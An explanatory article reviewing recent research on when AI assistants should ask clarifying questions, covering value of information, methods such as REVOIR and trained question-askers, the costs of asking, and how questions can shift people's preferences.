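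Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk." With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 points, even though the penalty for asking was close to zero. Without the examples, it roughly matched that policy with an eleventh of the questions. The assistant could not learn from corrections in this test, so the gain came from choosing better questions.

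Ordinary reasoning agents did not make this trade-off on their own. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini above its low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they have understood the request.

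An assistant can handle some ambiguous questions by covering several interpretations in one answer, without needing a question or a correction. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, though the scoring favored this approach by not penalizing long answers. A list works well for a question about a film, but an agent deciding whether to serve milk that might be sour has to choose one action.

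### Reducing uncertainty that does not matter

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is how much they expect the answer to reduce uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the result of a fair coin flip. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer can provide one bit, but the recruiter cares far more about the first.

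The milk carton example shows the same difference. When half the cartons are fresh, reading the date provides one bit of information and is worth 1 unit. When 90 percent are fresh, it provides only 0.47 bits but is worth 1.8 units. A rule that stops asking at a fixed confidence level also doesn't account for the stakes. If 99 percent of cartons are fresh, an agent that needs to be 95 percent sure would never read the date. Skipping the check makes little difference in the original example, but if spoiled milk were worth −300 to someone with a weak immune system, the check would be worth 1.98 units.

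Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method, in which the agent gets rewarded for being certain instead of for getting a good result. They built this version and compared it with REVOIR on ambiguous questions, using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the results with the most generous limits on how much users would read and write without penalty. A clarification is either a question or a correction.

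| Method | Questions, no corrections | Correctness | Clarifications, corrections allowed | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Asking until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

The last two methods had no such limits. The agent using information gain asked many more questions than REVOIR, but its answers were no better. When corrections were allowed, only REVOIR needed fewer clarifications in total. The differences in correctness are small, though, and the ordinary agent did slightly better than REVOIR in the last column. For comparison, answering directly scored 0.495, and an agent that had seen the right answer and restated it in its own words scored 0.619. Without corrections, REVOIR used about eight times as many tokens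 as the ordinary agent (21,500 against 2,600) because it has to simulate so many replies.

Information can also be useless because the agent doesn't respond to it well. Language models draft a few answers instead of comparing every possible one. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and each draft has an even chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible answer. With five drafts, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof guarantees that a question helps if it raises the best achievable reward by more than 0.08. With one draft, the number REVOIR used on the ambiguous questions, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 0.525.

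Models also disagree about which information is worth having. De Lima and Yang asked 11 open-weight models whether particular arguments were worth pursuing for various purposes. Most pairs of models had correlations between 0.2 and 0.6, but one model's correlations with the others were only 0.09 to 0.22. An assistant that uses a language model to estimate the value of its questions might therefore ask different questions if the model is changed. De Lima and Yang also point out that some conversations don't lead to a particular decision. A recruiter who learns that a candidate worked at NASA may want to hear more without yet knowing how they will use the information, and the formula doesn't account for this kind of interest.

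### Learning which questions to ask

An assistant can also learn from experience which questions are worth asking. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues trained one by hiding facts they already knew. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate facts and removed up to 15 from each. A language model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who had the full description and answered only what the assistant asked.

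At the end of each conversation, the assistant wrote its own description of the image. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description recovered. The researchers ran 32 conversations for each request and trained the assistant to act more as it had in those that scored above average. Because the reward came at the end, training could in principle favor an opening question that was useful only because of a later one. Methods that look one step ahead miss such questions.

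With one question allowed per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78.2 percent of the details, compared with 27.7 percent before training. Without any questions, it recovered 13.6 percent, compared with 14.8 percent before, so training had made it better at asking but not at guessing. When the trained assistants were allowed twice as many questions and could choose how many to ask, they tended to stop early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

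Pranav M R and colleagues then had 76 people try to reproduce photographs with the trained and untrained assistants. People could stop answering questions whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per image with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. The trained assistant's images still improved more, with an average gain of 0.0160 on a standard measure of similarity to the photograph, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained assistant's.

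However, the average conversation grew from 195 to 267 words, so people did not read or write less. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Training had limited the number of questions but not their length. Even so, the average round took less time, falling from 534 to 440 seconds.

The reward counted every hidden detail equally, although details can differ greatly in value. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the wood of the table matters more than the food. Weighting details by a language model's estimate of their importance barely changed the results, but the estimate can't account for a purpose nobody has stated.

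### When the person does not know

Asking works only if the person knows the answer. Suppose an agent can't see the date and asks the person whether the milk is fresh. If the person is right 90 percent of the time and 90 percent of cartons are fresh, the question is worth 0.81 × 2 − 0.01 × 30 = 1.32, compared with 1.8 for reading the date. If the person is right at most 62.5 percent of the time, the question is worth nothing, because serving the milk would be too risky even after a "yes". The agent should read the date on the carton and ask the person what the milk is for.

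People may also give no useful answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user brush off a fifth of the assistant's requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for this, but it still had the highest accuracy when corrections were impossible. If a brush-off reveals nothing about what the person wants, the value of a question is proportional to the chance of getting an answer. A question worth 0.6 when the person always answers is worth 0.3 when they answer half the time.

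The case is harder when a person has no preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as ask about them. In its study of shoppers choosing a sweater, some people could answer a direct question, such as which neckline they preferred, while others formed a preference only after seeing more material. Participants in Pranav M R and colleagues' study did not have this difficulty, because the photograph they were trying to reproduce stayed in front of them.

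### What a question costs

Questions take attention and can be intrusive. The chatbot for college applicants could ask every student about their family's income. With the earlier numbers, knowing the income would raise the average benefit of the financial-aid notice from 3.2 to 4 units, a gain of 0.8 units per student. If the effort and discomfort of answering outweigh that gain, the chatbot should show the notice to everyone without asking.

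Both algorithms simplify these costs. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question. REVOIR lets the user set a word limit for each message. The cost is zero up to that limit, then rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. Neither rule accounts for the annoyance of being interrupted at a bad moment or the embarrassment of being asked a personal question.

*Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), adds the option of staying silent and waiting. Waiting has value because the agent may learn the missing fact without asking. If the person gets out a frying pan and flour, the agent can guess that the milk is for pancakes.

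In their survey, Tang and colleagues also separate a person's preferences from their permission. An agent can estimate from past behavior whether someone would like it to throw out the old milk, but it can't infer that they have authorized it to do so. They treat permission as something to verify, so the agent may have to ask even when it is almost certain of the answer.

### When asking changes the preference

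The formula assumes that asking a question doesn't change the person's values. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin. This is a one-step hypothetical, a brief question that gets a person to judge something they may not have thought about, without otherwise changing them. In theory, an agent could consider how the person would answer each of many such questions if it were the first one asked, at different times and in different words.

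In Armstrong's example, a person's valuations of a violin average about 5.5, but they vary between morning, midday and evening, and they also change when the question accurately mentions that the violin is handmade. The agent could use the average, but it might do better to ask which time of day best represents the person's values. It would also have to work out whether the person has a strong, genuine preference for handmade things or is briefly reacting to a pleasant word. This is the same problem as with the two collectors, one of whom cared about a painting's history while the other was only swayed by its label.

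In practice, the agent could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. Armstrong suggests learning the general pattern from other objects instead. If the agent already knows how the person's valuations shift with the time of day and the word "handmade", it can adjust a single answer about the violin for those effects.

Experiments suggest that questions affect people, but usually only slightly. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 published tests in which researchers asked people whether they intended or expected to do something. Asking made people more likely to do it, with an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. In one study, questions about exercise raised the share of students who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 percent.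 The effect was larger for behavior that was easy or socially desirable. In some studies, people with a negative attitude toward the behavior became less likely to do it after being asked.

These experiments show that an agent can't always treat what a person does after a question as evidence of what they would have done without it. A shopping assistant that asks, "Do you plan to buy organic milk?" may cause some of the purchases it then records as preferences. The experiments measured behavior rather than what people valued, so they don't show that a question about a violin would change how much someone wants it.

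A commenter on Armstrong's post questioned whether the later answers are the ones to distrust, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. Someone asked about the violin for the first time might name a price at random, then remember that they have nowhere to keep it, so the question has helped them find out what they want. But a question that only makes "handmade" sound appealing can produce the same change in price. The agent can get some evidence about which happened by asking again on another day without using the word, because a preference the person has thought through should last longer than a reaction to the wording.
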